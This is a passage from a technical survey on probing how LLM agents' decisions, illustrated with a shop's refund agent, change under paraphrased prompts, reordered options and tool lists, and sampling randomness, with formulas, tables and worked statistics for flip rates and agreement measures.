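*AgentDiff* is the most direct comparison of how different kinds of variants affect agents. Zhang and Guo tested 68 combinations of model, question set and way of working. Two of the question sets contained mathematics problems, and the third contained factual questions that require several documents. The models either reasoned in writing or alternated between reasoning and actions. Zhang and Guo made about 11,150 variants of 1,530 original questions and counted how often a model's final answer to a variant differed from its answer to the original, whether or not the original answer was right.

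Among edits matched for size, paraphrases and synonym swaps changed the answer 19.7 percentage points more often than reordering, formatting and irrelevant sentences did. Without the matching, the gap was 18.9 points. Four measures of edit size gave similar results, so the gap isn't just due to paraphrases changing more of the text.

The figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, the gap was only 11.1 points outside the Qwen models, which implies an average of about 40 points in the 20 settings that used Qwen. Second, a small Qwen model wrote most of the paraphrases and another approved them. If the second model approved some paraphrases that changed the question, the answers to those should have changed too. The layout variants carried less of this risk because code produced them by fixed rules.

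A second judge, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, reviewed 1,486 of the first judge's decisions, and the two agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With the second judge, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 settings. The paper's breakdown by model ability and task type is also hard to reconcile with the main result. The gap was positive in 64 of the 68 settings overall, but in only 14 of the 28 settings in that breakdown.

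Zhang and Guo report no repeat runs of the unchanged questions, so their change rates include any random variation. This affects the individual rates more than the gap between them. Suppose answers changed in 35% of paraphrases and 15% of layout variants. If asking the same question again changed 12% of answers, the paraphrases added about 23 points and the layout changes only about 3. If asking again changed none, the variants account for the full 35% and 15%. The gap is 20 points in both cases, and only repeat runs could show which case holds.

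Liu and Chu's results seem to suggest the opposite, since typing and punctuation errors disturbed a model more than changed words did. But they measured changes inside the model instead of final answers, and their paraphrases replaced at most three words. A probe should include both kinds of variant, with more rewordings than layout changes, and report the flips for each kind separately.

### Why the first action can hide the effect

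Zhang and Guo recorded 1,800 runs of Qwen2.5-14B, a model they had kept out of the main comparison, to see where the differences began. Paraphrases mostly left the first action unchanged. From the second step on, the model's written reasoning was less similar to the original after paraphrases than after layout changes, by 5.6 points at step two and about nine at steps three and four.

Part of this drift may be only vocabulary, because a model given the word "purchased" is likely to write "purchased". The drift also changed few outcomes, as paraphrases changed the model's final answers only about one percentage point more often than layout changes did. The finding comes from one model's answers to test questions and may not hold for a shop's agent, but the warning about where to probe is sensible for other reasons too.

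The agent will first look up order 7731 under almost any wording of the complaint, so the probe has to test the refund decision itself.

However, the frozen state contains everything the agent did after reading the original wording, including the questions it asked the customer and the records it opened. Variants that start from that state therefore test only the last step. The probe can't detect whether another wording of the first message would have led the agent to ask for a photo of the leak.

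Testing the whole path means rewording the customer's first message and running the case again from the beginning. The program can reuse saved tool results, but it also needs read-only access to the records because the agent may look up something it didn't look up the first time. This takes several times as much compute as probing one step, so it suits tests on past cases before the agent goes live, and perhaps a few very large refunds afterwards.

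### How sensitive current models are

Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that formatting alone could shift a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Many later papers treated sensitivity to wording as a basic weakness of language models, but the models in those early tests are long out of date.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, without letting it write an answer. Under this method, the open model Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its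 answers and another model judged them, the standard deviation was half a point.

People checked the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. Across the six sets, 73% of the questions kept the same result, right or wrong, under every template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did. Hua and colleagues present these figures as high, and they may be for comparing models. They are less reassuring for a probe, because about a quarter of the questions overall switched between right and wrong across the 12 wordings, even though the models always picked their most likely next token. The share of questions with changed answers may be higher, since a switch from one wrong answer to another doesn't count.

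Both results can be true because gains and losses cancel out in an average. If a new template makes a model miss three questions it used to get right and get right three it used to miss, its accuracy stays the same even though six answers have changed. A company choosing between two models can ignore those changes, but they matter to a shop deciding whether to refund one customer, because the template could change the decision.

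In newer work on agents, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 τ-bench airline customer-service tasks that remained after removing those with known errors. For each task, GPT-4o wrote five versions in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, fragments and typing errors. The researchers defined prompt robustness as the success rate on these versions divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. It varied more between models than their other robustness measures did.

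Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes each model's figures from the final version of the study. For that version, the researchers closed three routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers. The *Benchmark* page lists GAIA scores from 0.66 to 1.00, with a median of 0.82. The four most accurate agents scored between 0.77 and 0.96. GPT-5.5, which solved 62.8% of the tasks according to the *Agent* page, scored 0.91.

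On the airline tasks, most recent models lost little. GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.00 in Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 in the university's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. With only 26 tasks, a couple of failures could account for much of the difference.

Rabanser and colleagues attribute the contrast between the benchmarks to how much freedom the agent has. A customer-service agent has a short list of tools, so a slightly different reading of a request usually leads to the same tool call. An agent that can search the whole web may start on a different line of search and stay on it.

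Scoring may be another reason. GAIA's graders compare the agent's answer with the expected one almost character by character, while τ-bench's graders check the final state of the database. If a casual question leads the agent to format its answer casually, GAIA will mark it wrong, which is the kind of error Hua and colleagues describe. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Either way, a refund agent resembles the airline agent more than the web researcher, so its builders can expect a smaller average effect.

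Prompt robustness, like average accuracy, can hide losses on some tasks behind gains on others. A high score is also weak evidence of quality, because an agent that fails most tasks under every wording has few successes to lose. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a perfect 1.00 for a model that solved only 20.5% of the tasks.

These studies suggest that wording has a modest effect on the average accuracy of good current models, at least in tasks with few possible actions. Individual decisions, which are what a probe tests, still change with the wording.

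### Rewording the tools

An agent also reads the descriptions of its tools, so changing them can alter its decisions. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* reports that in the verb experiments, removing the tool description raised the probability that Qwen3-8B would call the tool after an analysis request from 0.004 to 0.41. Replacing the description with other text of the same length caused a smaller increase, so both the content of the description and the length of the context mattered.

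Smaller changes can matter too. Rabanser and colleagues renamed the tools' parameters (from "reservation_id" to "reservationId", for example), changed the formats of times and dates, and wrapped the results in an extra layer of structure. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 kept 92% of its success rate after these changes, whereas rewording the customer's request had not lowered its success rate at all. The number of tasks was again small, so this result should be read with caution, but it would be a mistake to assume that a model that handles reworded requests will also handle changes in how its tools and data are formatted.

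Rewording a tool's description can also change what the tool appears to do. "Refunds an order" and "Submits a refund for approval" might describe the same function in the shop's software, but an agent may call it more readily under the second description, which implies that a person will check the refund before any money moves.

Customers word their complaints differently, while the tool descriptions stay the same from one refund to the next. The probe should therefore keep the descriptions fixed in every variant, and the shop should rerun its past cases whenever a developer edits them.

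## Reordering options and tools

Reordered variants of the refund question are easy to build because code can shuffle a list without accidentally changing any facts. The results are harder to interpret because a model can favour an option for its position in the list or for its label.

### A preference for a place or for a label

If a model keeps answering "A", it may favour the first option or the letter A. In an ordinary list the first option is always A, so both preferences produce the same answers. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about scientific papers that chose D for 22 of 50 four-option questions, nearly twice as often as expected by chance. D was also the last option, so the system could have favoured either the letter or the position.

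To separate the two, the program has to move the labels independently of the options:

> (C) Pass the case to a person. (B) Refund the order. (A) Ask for a receipt. (D) Decline the refund.

A model that chooses by content and favours a refund will answer B, one that favours the first position will answer C, and one that favours the letter A will answer A. A single answer could be chance, so the shop should try several such lists on a few dozen past cases. *ABCD* (2026) instead removes the content by using questions made of random words, so any regular pattern in the answers must come from the labels, the positions or the format.

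Scrambled labels look odd and can lower accuracy, so they are better for diagnosing a model before launch than for checking a live refund. A live probe only needs to show whether the decision changes, and ordinary reordering is enough for that because it exposes both preferences at once.

### Rotating the list

Two options have two possible orders and three have six, so a probe can run them all. Four options have 24 orders and five have 120, which is too many to run while a customer waits. The usual shortcut is rotation, in which the probe moves the last option to the top, asks again, and repeats until the list is back in its original order. Four options need four runs, and each option appears once in every position and once under every letter.

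| Order | A | B | C | D | Model that follows content | Model that follows the first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund | Decline | Ask for receipt | Pass to a person | A: refund | A: refund |
| 2 | Pass to a person | Refund | Decline | Ask for receipt | B: refund | A: pass to a person |
| 3 | Ask for receipt | Pass to a person | Refund | Decline | C: refund | A: ask for receipt |
| 4 | Decline | Ask for receipt | Pass to a person | Refund | D: refund | A: decline |

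Comparing actions shows no flips for the first model, which answered A, B, C, D, and flips in all three reordered variants for the second, which answered A, A, A, A. Comparing letters would give the opposite result, with the first model appearing erratic and the second steady.

Real models do produce the second pattern. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) asked the very small model Qwen3-0.6B which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The normal version chose flashlights and batteries in all four rotations. A heavily compressed version answered A in all four, regardless of which option was labeled A.

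Rotation can miss some order effects because it mostly keeps the same neighbours together. In three of the four orders above, "pass to a person" comes directly before "refund", but "refund" never comes directly before "pass to a person". Reversing the list and rotating it again adds four orders, including some with that missing arrangement. Khan and colleagues averaged a model's probabilities over the four ordinary rotations, then over the four reversed ones, and compared the two resulting choices. The choices still differed on 19% of questions for Qwen3-0.6B and 15% for Qwen3-1.7B. They should differ less often for larger models, but a decision that stays the same under rotation could still change under another order. With a limit of ten variants, using three rotations and one reversed list would leave six for rewordings and irrelevant text.

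### Two explanations from 2023

Much of the later work builds on two studies from 2023. In one, *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (August 2023) tested GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT on five sets of questions. They used the known answers to look for the option orders that helped and hurt each model most. GPT-4 scored 71.9% on high school chemistry with the original orders, but could score from about 48% to 90% with others. Across all the tests, the gap between the best and worst scores ranged from about 13 to 75 percentage points. These are extreme cases, because nobody uses the correct answers to arrange a real list.

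Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attributed the changes to the model being unsure which of its top two or three options is right, which lets position bias decide between them. They supported this by finding larger gaps on the tasks where the models made more mistakes. They also asked the models whether more than one option was highly probable, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions whose answers had changed. This last result is weak evidence, because a model might answer yes for most questions.

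*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) provides better evidence. It rotated the options for 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and measured the gap between the two leading options in the original order. A narrow gap predicted that the answer would change, not that it was wrong, with a median AUROC of 0.85. This fits the 2023 explanation well, but it doesn't prove that uncertainty causes the changes. If an agent only slightly prefers giving a refund to passing the case to a person, the order of those options may determine which it chooses.

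*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, September 2023) attributes more of the effect of reordering to the option labels. It tests 20 models, partly on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on the original questions, 68.2% when every correct answer was moved to A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was moved to D.

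To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 points with normal lists. Scrambling the letters, so that B might come first and A third, only lowered it to 5.1. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the option lowered it to 1.0, so the model mostly preferred certain letters rather than positions. Telling it that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias didn't help. Some other models still strongly preferred certain positions when the letters were removed.

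More recent work suggests the opposite. On legal exam questions, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that an option's position mattered more than its letter. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 candidates, and most models favoured the early ones even when the numbering ran backwards. Which effect is stronger evidently depends on the model and the task, so a builder who needs to know should run the scrambled-label test on their own agent.

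### What newer models do

Order effects have shrunk considerably, at least on questions with clear answers. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that rotation changed the answers of Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model, in at most 2.4% of cases on three sets of simple classification questions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of moving every correct answer to one letter, using MMLU and newer models with their built-in reasoning mode turned off. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst letter.

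| Model | Answering directly | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Writing out some reasoning reduced the gap for most models, and Li and colleagues describe models with a full reasoning mode as nearly immune. This is another reason to give each variant the same room to reason as the agent had. But in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), reasoning strengthened position bias in most of the four small models tested. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, so a shop with customers in several languages should test each language.

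As with rewordings, average accuracy can hide changes that cancel out. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options on questions from the American law school admission test changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for leading models and 25% to 30% for small ones. Gains and losses were about equal, which suggests randomness more than a preference for a position. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) states that a model unaffected by order can't have a position bias, but a model with no position bias overall may still be affected by order. A probe needs to detect both position bias and order effects that cancel out on average.

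Answers are less stable on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested the effect of option order as part of a larger audit of whether agreement is a sign of correctness. For each of 48 very hard science questions, Ding collected 50 answers with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two random orders. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders for 35% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Taking the most common of 50 answers removes much of the ordinary randomness, although a nearly tied vote can still switch by chance. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, compared with 25% for an even spread. The percentages are only a rough guide to what a current agent would do, because the test used just 48 questions and two models that don't reason at length before answering.

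Whether a test can detect position bias also depends on how hard the questions are. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 3, on questions from five MMLU subjects, with the answer options in every possible order. Across 24,000 calls, position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Tamba concludes that finding no bias above that range means the bias was not measurable, not that the model is unbiased.

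Ok and colleagues show that high accuracy limits how many answers can change when the options are rotated. If a question's answer changes, at least one of its four answers must be wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in four orders each and gets 99% of the 400 answers right. It made only four mistakes, so at most four questions can have changed, even if its preferences would be strong on harder questions. A shop that tests its agent on easy refunds will get a clean result but learn little about how the agent will handle a harder case like the espresso machine.

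The same split appears when models judge other texts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in five 2026 language models used as judges, but eight specialised decision models still had it. A builder who switches to one of those to save money should test it separately. However, when *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a piece of machine learning research and a copy with a planted flaw, they often picked the original in one order and the flawed copy in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest order effects.

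When Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw in 92% of cases, so most of these correct choices were not lucky guesses. The model could find the flaw, but whether it chose on that basis depended on which text came first. Order can therefore affect how a model weighs a case, as well as which letter it picks.

### Why letter counts can mislead

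Ok and colleagues show that counting how often an agent answers A, B, C or D to detect order effects mixes two quantities. The first is how often answers change with the order. The second, which they call the positional skew, is how strongly the changing answers lean towards particular letters.

Suppose the probe rotates the four options for each refund. If the agent chooses the same action every time, its four answers fall once on each letter. Only decisions that change can make the letter counts uneven. Let *F* be the share of decisions that change in at least one rotation, *f* the share of all answers that fall on a given letter, and *g* the same share among the changing decisions only. Then, for each letter:

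> *f* = (1 − *F*) × ¼ + *F* × *g*

Subtracting ¼ from both sides gives *f* − ¼ = *F* × (*g* − ¼). Taking the standard deviation across the four letters then gives:

> SD(*f*) = *F* × SD(*g*)

The unevenness of the letter counts equals the share of decisions that change, *F*, times the skew. Ok and colleagues call *F* the flip rate, but it is measured across decisions, whereas a probe's flip rate is measured across variants of a single decision.

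Two invented agents show the problem. Each handles 100 refunds in four rotations, giving 400 answers.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that change (*F*) | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Letters in the changing decisions | A 50, B 10, C 10, D 10 | A 110, B 70, C 70, D 70 |
| Positional skew, SD(*g*) | 0.217 | 0.054 |
| Letters in all 400 answers | A 130, B 90, C 90, D 90 | A 130, B 90, C 90, D 90 |
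| Unevenness, SD(*f*) | 0.043 | 0.043 |

The letter counts are identical, but the second agent changes its mind on four times as many refunds.

One common correction estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that preference out of its probabilities. Ok and colleagues found that this mostly reduced the skew and left the share of changing answers almost the same. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the changing answers, but partly by making some answers consistently wrong. If the first agent's letter counts improve after a correction, the shop still has to rotate the options again to find out whether its refund decisions are steadier.

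### Reordering the tool list

An agent usually chooses from a list of tools instead of lettered options, and the order of that list can matter a lot when two tools look alike. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two identical copies of the single tool each request needed. GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, sometimes calling both. Qwen2.5-7B used the first correctly in 76.7% and never used the second correctly. The researchers added 1 and 2 to the tool's name to tell the copies apart, so a preference for the label "1" may explain part of the gap.

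*BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on real tools that do the same job, such as competing weather services. It used ten groups of five tools, with 100 requests per group, and ran every request with the tool list in five rotations. The position bias score is the share of choices that would have to move for all five positions to be chosen equally often, so a model that always picked the first tool would score 0.8. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.50, GPT-4.1 mini 0.42 and Qwen3-235B, the lowest, 0.17. Position mattered most when a model had no clear favourite among the tools, which again fits the 2023 explanation.

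*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) found the same pattern when five models chose between two tools for placing an order. When the tools differed only in their own name or their server's name, every model picked the first in at least 92% of trials. When the tools took their parameters in different formats, the GPT model chose its preferred format in 97% of trials, wherever it was listed. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that a small OpenAI model strongly preferred the first of two identical listings. However, it strongly preferred whichever tool was second when one of them was praised but had too low a limit for the request. A builder therefore can't correct for order by assuming that the first tool has an advantage.

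The effect of order can almost disappear when the tools are clearly different. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested 15 distinct tools in five orders. Instruction-tuned models with at least four billion parameters chose the correct tool nearly every time, wherever it appeared in the list. A refund agent is probably closer to this case, since refunding an order and passing it to a person are very different actions. If a shop has added a second refund tool next to the old one, its agent is closer to the case of the two copies, although switching between two equally good tools doesn't make either choice bad.

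Testing the order of the tool list requires re-running the agent's step, because a separate question doesn't include the list. With a dozen tools, a full rotation takes a dozen runs. A shorter test puts the proposed tool first, in the middle and last, and swaps it once with the closest alternative. Tool definitions usually come near the start of the context, so reordering them prevents most of the prompt cache from being reused, and each run costs nearly the full price.

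For an agent with a fixed tool list, this test belongs with the pre-launch checks on past cases. Some agents instead retrieve a short list of tools from a large catalogue for each request, as Blankenstein and colleagues describe. The order may then differ between customers, so a live probe of a high-stakes action should also reorder the tools.

### When the order means something

Shuffling preserves meaning only if the order is arbitrary. If the customer writes, "I'd like a replacement, or failing that a refund," swapping the two changes her request. Steps such as checking the receipt, then asking for a photo, then paying also stop making sense in another order. Order also matters in search results sorted by relevance, since a clerk would reasonably start at the top.

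Policies can hide an order that decides the case. Imagine that the shop's policy tells the agent to apply the first rule that fits:

1. Refund faulty goods within 30 days if there is a receipt.
2. Pass any refund over $1,500 to a manager.

Both rules apply to the $1,840 espresso machine, so the correct decision depends on their order. The agent should refund the machine if the rules are in this order and pass the case on if they are reversed. A probe that shuffled the rules would therefore record a flip even if the agent had read them correctly. Shuffling also causes problems with options that refer to one another, such as "both A and C" or "none of the above", but code can check for these first.

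When the order of a list carries meaning, the program should write that meaning into each item where possible. For example, "Customer's first choice: replacement" means the same thing anywhere in the list, as does a search result with its relevance score attached. If this isn't practical, the program should not reorder the list.

Agents can also treat the order of a list as meaningful when nobody intended it to be. *The Default Trap* (2026) reversed the account list that agents saw in simulated retail and airline tasks. The share of runs in which they chose the original default fell by 63 to 98 percentage points, in one case from 96.7% to zero. Explicit priorities strongly affected the choice in either order. If a probe finds that an agent refunds to whichever payment card comes first, the shop can specify which card to use and rerun the same rotations.

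## Scoring the answers and allowing for randomness

Reordering the customer's payment cards might change which card the agent refunds, even though it calls the refund tool both times. The program needs a rule for whether that counts as a flip. It also has to allow for chance, because a model can give two different answers to the same question.

### When two proposed actions are the same

The loosest rule compares only tool names, so it would treat refunds of $1,840 and $18.40 as the same action. The strictest rule compares the full text of the calls, so it would record a flip whenever the agent worded its note to the accounts team differently.

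In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six older models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, to measure how much the parts of a call vary. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tool names and 0.69 for the arguments. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word, so a program should not compare the agent's prose. Agents whose arguments varied more did not fail noticeably more often, because many of the differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. Differences in a refund's arguments matter more, since one wrong digit in the amount costs money.

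How much the arguments matter depends on the tools. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored agents' consistency under both rules, and the scores that included arguments predicted success slightly better on average. In a simulated household, "go to" made up 41% to 60% of the steps, and the name alone doesn't show where the agent is going. In phone-style apps, where agents used around 200 different functions, scores based on names alone predicted success slightly better. A shop with one refund tool is more like the household, because most of the decision is in the arguments.

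A good compromise is to compare the arguments one at a time, after removing differences that have no effect. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) converted each call into a syntax tree, a structured form that ignores the order of the arguments. This gave better uncertainty scores than exact text matching in eight of ten test sets. Using a language model to judge whether two calls meant the same thing did worse than exact matching, so code should do the comparison. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found calls that differed only in whether the agent had filled in an optional setting, so the program should fill in default values before comparing calls.

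Suppose the pending decision is to refund $1,840 for order 7731 to the original card, with the note "leak reported".

| What differs in the variant's call | Same action? |
|---|---|
| The arguments are in another order, or the amount is 1840.00 | Yes |
| An optional setting is missing instead of set to its default | Yes |
| The note reads "faulty machine" | Yes |
| The amount is $1,800 | No |
| The money goes to another card or to store credit | No |
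| The order number is different | No |

The wording of a note can cause harm if somebody will act on it. For example, the shop could lose a machine it might have repaired and resold because of a note that reads "Customer may keep the machine."

Two different calls can also have the same effect. For example, a refund tool called without an amount and a card-credit tool called with $1,840 may both return the full price. The surest test is to run each call on its own disposable copy of the shop's database, with no connection to the payment system, and compare the resulting records. This takes more work to set up, so it makes sense mainly when the agent has several ways of doing the same thing.

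If the agent replies to the customer instead of calling a tool, a model has to sort the replies by what they ask or promise. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, used a model to merge equivalent actions, such as answering "N/A" and "Not found", before counting votes for an agent's next step. Success on one set of long web tasks still fell from 22.6% with one proposed action per step to 15.1% with a vote among 20. They suspect that votes for the same action were still split between different phrasings. The same fault in a probe would inflate the flip rate, because replies that differ only in wording would count as different decisions.

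### Four measures on one set of answers

Suppose an agent answers ten variants of the espresso machine question with "refund" seven times, "pass the case to a person" twice and "ask for a receipt" once. The pending decision is "refund".

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of answers that differ from the pending decision | 3 ÷ 10 | 0.30 |
| Pairwise agreement | Share of all pairs of answers that match | (21 + 1) ÷ 45 | 0.49 |
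| Entropy | −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each action's share of the answers | 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 | 0.80 nats |
| Top-two margin | Share of the most common action minus the share of the second | 0.7 − 0.2 | 0.50 |

Ten answers make 45 pairs. The seven refunds make 21 matching pairs and the two answers that pass the case to a person make one more, so pairwise agreement, the share of pairs that match, is 22/45, or about 0.49. Ma and colleagues show that if the answers are independent, pairwise agreement is an unbiased estimate of the chance that two new answers would match. Entropy is zero when every answer is the same and ln 4 when four actions are equally common, which is about 1.39 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms.

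The measures can rank two sets of answers differently for stability. If the single "ask for a receipt" answer had been a third "pass the case to a person", the flip rate would still be 0.3. Pairwise agreement would rise to 0.53 and entropy would fall to 0.61, both signs of more stability. The margin would shrink to 0.4, a sign of less stability, because the runner-up would be closer to the most common answer.

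If all ten answers were "pass the case to a person", pairwise agreement and the margin would both be 1 and entropy would be 0. Those are perfect scores, although every answer contradicts the refund the agent is about to make. Only the flip rate compares the answers with the pending decision, and here it would be 1. It should be the main score, reported with one of the others to show whether most flips are to the same alternative.

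### Why a flip may be chance

The software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives the candidates. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace how one such pick can change what an agent does. Their main example is a support agent that might respond to the same message by asking a question, checking the account or recommending that a person take over. If a model has an 80% chance of choosing "refund" under every wording, it will choose something else for two variants in ten on average, even though the wording has no effect.

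Developers can sometimes fix the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, so that a run repeats exactly. Hydari and Iqbal explain that this often fails with a hosted model because the seed doesn't control which requests the server processes together, how it rounds numbers or which hardware routines it uses. Each of these can slightly change the probabilities before the software picks a token.

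Removing the randomness would also hide how close a decision is. Suppose the model must answer with one letter, and gives the letter for "refund" a probability of 51% and the letter for "pass the case to a person" 49%. If the software always picks the most likely token, every repeat will return "refund". The probe should therefore keep the agent's own settings and measure the randomness separately.

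### Comparing agreement within and between wordings

To separate the effect of wording from randomness, the program can ask the question more than once in each wording and estimate *W*, the chance that two answers to the same wording agree, and *B*, the chance that two answers to different wordings agree. Random variation lowers both, but a change of wording can lower only *B*, so the wording effect is *W* − *B*. If wording has no effect, the difference is zero, however random the model's answers are.

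In an invented example, the program gives the agent two wordings of the same question, ten times each. The agent answers "refund" nine times to the first wording and six times to the second. All its other answers are "pass the case to a person".

- Within the first wording, 36 of 45 pairs agree, or 0.80.
- Within the second, 21 of 45 pairs agree, or 0.47. The average of the two gives *W* = 0.63.
- Between the wordings, 9 × 6 pairs agree on "refund" and 1 × 4 on passing the case on. That is 58 of 100, so *B* = 0.58.
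- The estimated wording effect is 0.63 − 0.58 = 0.05.

Nine refunds out of ten for one wording and six out of ten for the other could easily be luck. If all 20 answers were written on cards, shuffled and dealt into two piles of ten, about 30% of deals would split the refunds at least this unevenly. This figure is the *p*-value from Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually want it below 5% before they call a difference real. With the same proportions, 18 and 12 refunds out of 20 give a *p*-value of about 6%, and 27 and 18 out of 30 give about 1.5%. Even a difference this large therefore takes more than 20 answers per wording to confirm, which is too many to collect while a customer waits.

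*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the same shuffling idea to free text. Its test scores how similar each pair of answers is in meaning, then compares the scores for pairs from the original prompt with the scores for pairs across the two prompts. Reshuffling reuses the answers already collected, so it needs no extra model calls. The test measures within-prompt agreement only for the original prompt, so the result can depend on which wording counts as the original. Averaging over both wordings, as in the example, avoids this.

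With enough answers, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R.A. Fisher was great, with and without the dots in his initials. (One description of the experiment also changes "great" to "a great man".) From 168,700 answers to each version, they estimated the chance of a "yes" at 87.0% for one and 94.8% for the other. The *p*-value was practically zero, yet few users would care about the difference, so a shop should look at the size of *W* − *B* as well as its *p*-value.

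Acharyya and colleagues propose comparing a new wording with a set of wordings that people already accept as equivalent, and flagging it only if its answers are far from those of every wording in the set. This method suits checking question templates before launch. If eleven templates return "refund" between 80% and 95% of the time on the same case and a twelfth returns it 40% of the time, somebody should check whether the twelfth has changed the question.

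### How many variants to run

If a share *q* of all suitable wordings would flip a decision, the chance that *n* independent variants show no flip is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For example, if a fifth of wordings would flip it, five variants show no flip about 33% of the time, and fourteen show none about 4% of the time.

| Share of wordings that would flip | 5 variants all agree | 10 all agree | 14 all agree | 30 all agree |
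|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 49% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 23% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 4% | 0.1% |

Ten matching answers are weaker evidence of a stable decision than they look. If about a quarter of wordings would flip the decision, ten variants would still all agree roughly 5% of the time. This calculation assumes the variants are independent, so near-copies can't be counted as separate variants.

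With a fixed number of calls, the program has to choose between more wordings and more repeats of each. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the variance in a model's results into parts due to the question, the wording and the repeat, each of which shrinks as researchers average over more of them. For a single refund decision, the variance of the measured flip rate is:

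> *V*(wording) ÷ *m* + *V*(chance) ÷ (*m* × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of wordings and *r* is the number of answers to each. Suppose 80% of answers are "refund", with a variance of 0.04 due to wording and 0.12 due to chance. The last column shows the standard error, the square root of the total.

| Use of 20 calls | Wording part | Chance part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 wordings, 10 answers each | 0.020 | 0.006 | 16 points |
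| 10 wordings, 2 answers each | 0.004 | 0.006 | 10 points |
| 20 wordings, 1 answer each | 0.002 | 0.006 | 9 points |

Asking twenty wordings once each gives the most precise flip rate, but without repeats the program can't calculate *W*. Asking ten wordings twice each is only slightly less precise and provides ten pairs for *W* and 180 for *B*. A live probe limited to ten calls should use ten different variants, and the shop can measure *W* on past cases.

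Running more variants won't average out the effects of the model, temperature and rule for matching actions if the program always uses the same ones. To measure how much the flip rate depends on one of these choices, the shop would have to change it and run the cases again.

### Averaging over past cases

Ten pairs are too few to estimate *W* reliably for one refund. If the true value is 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Averaging the results of the same design over a few hundred past refunds can show whether wording affects the agent's decisions in general.

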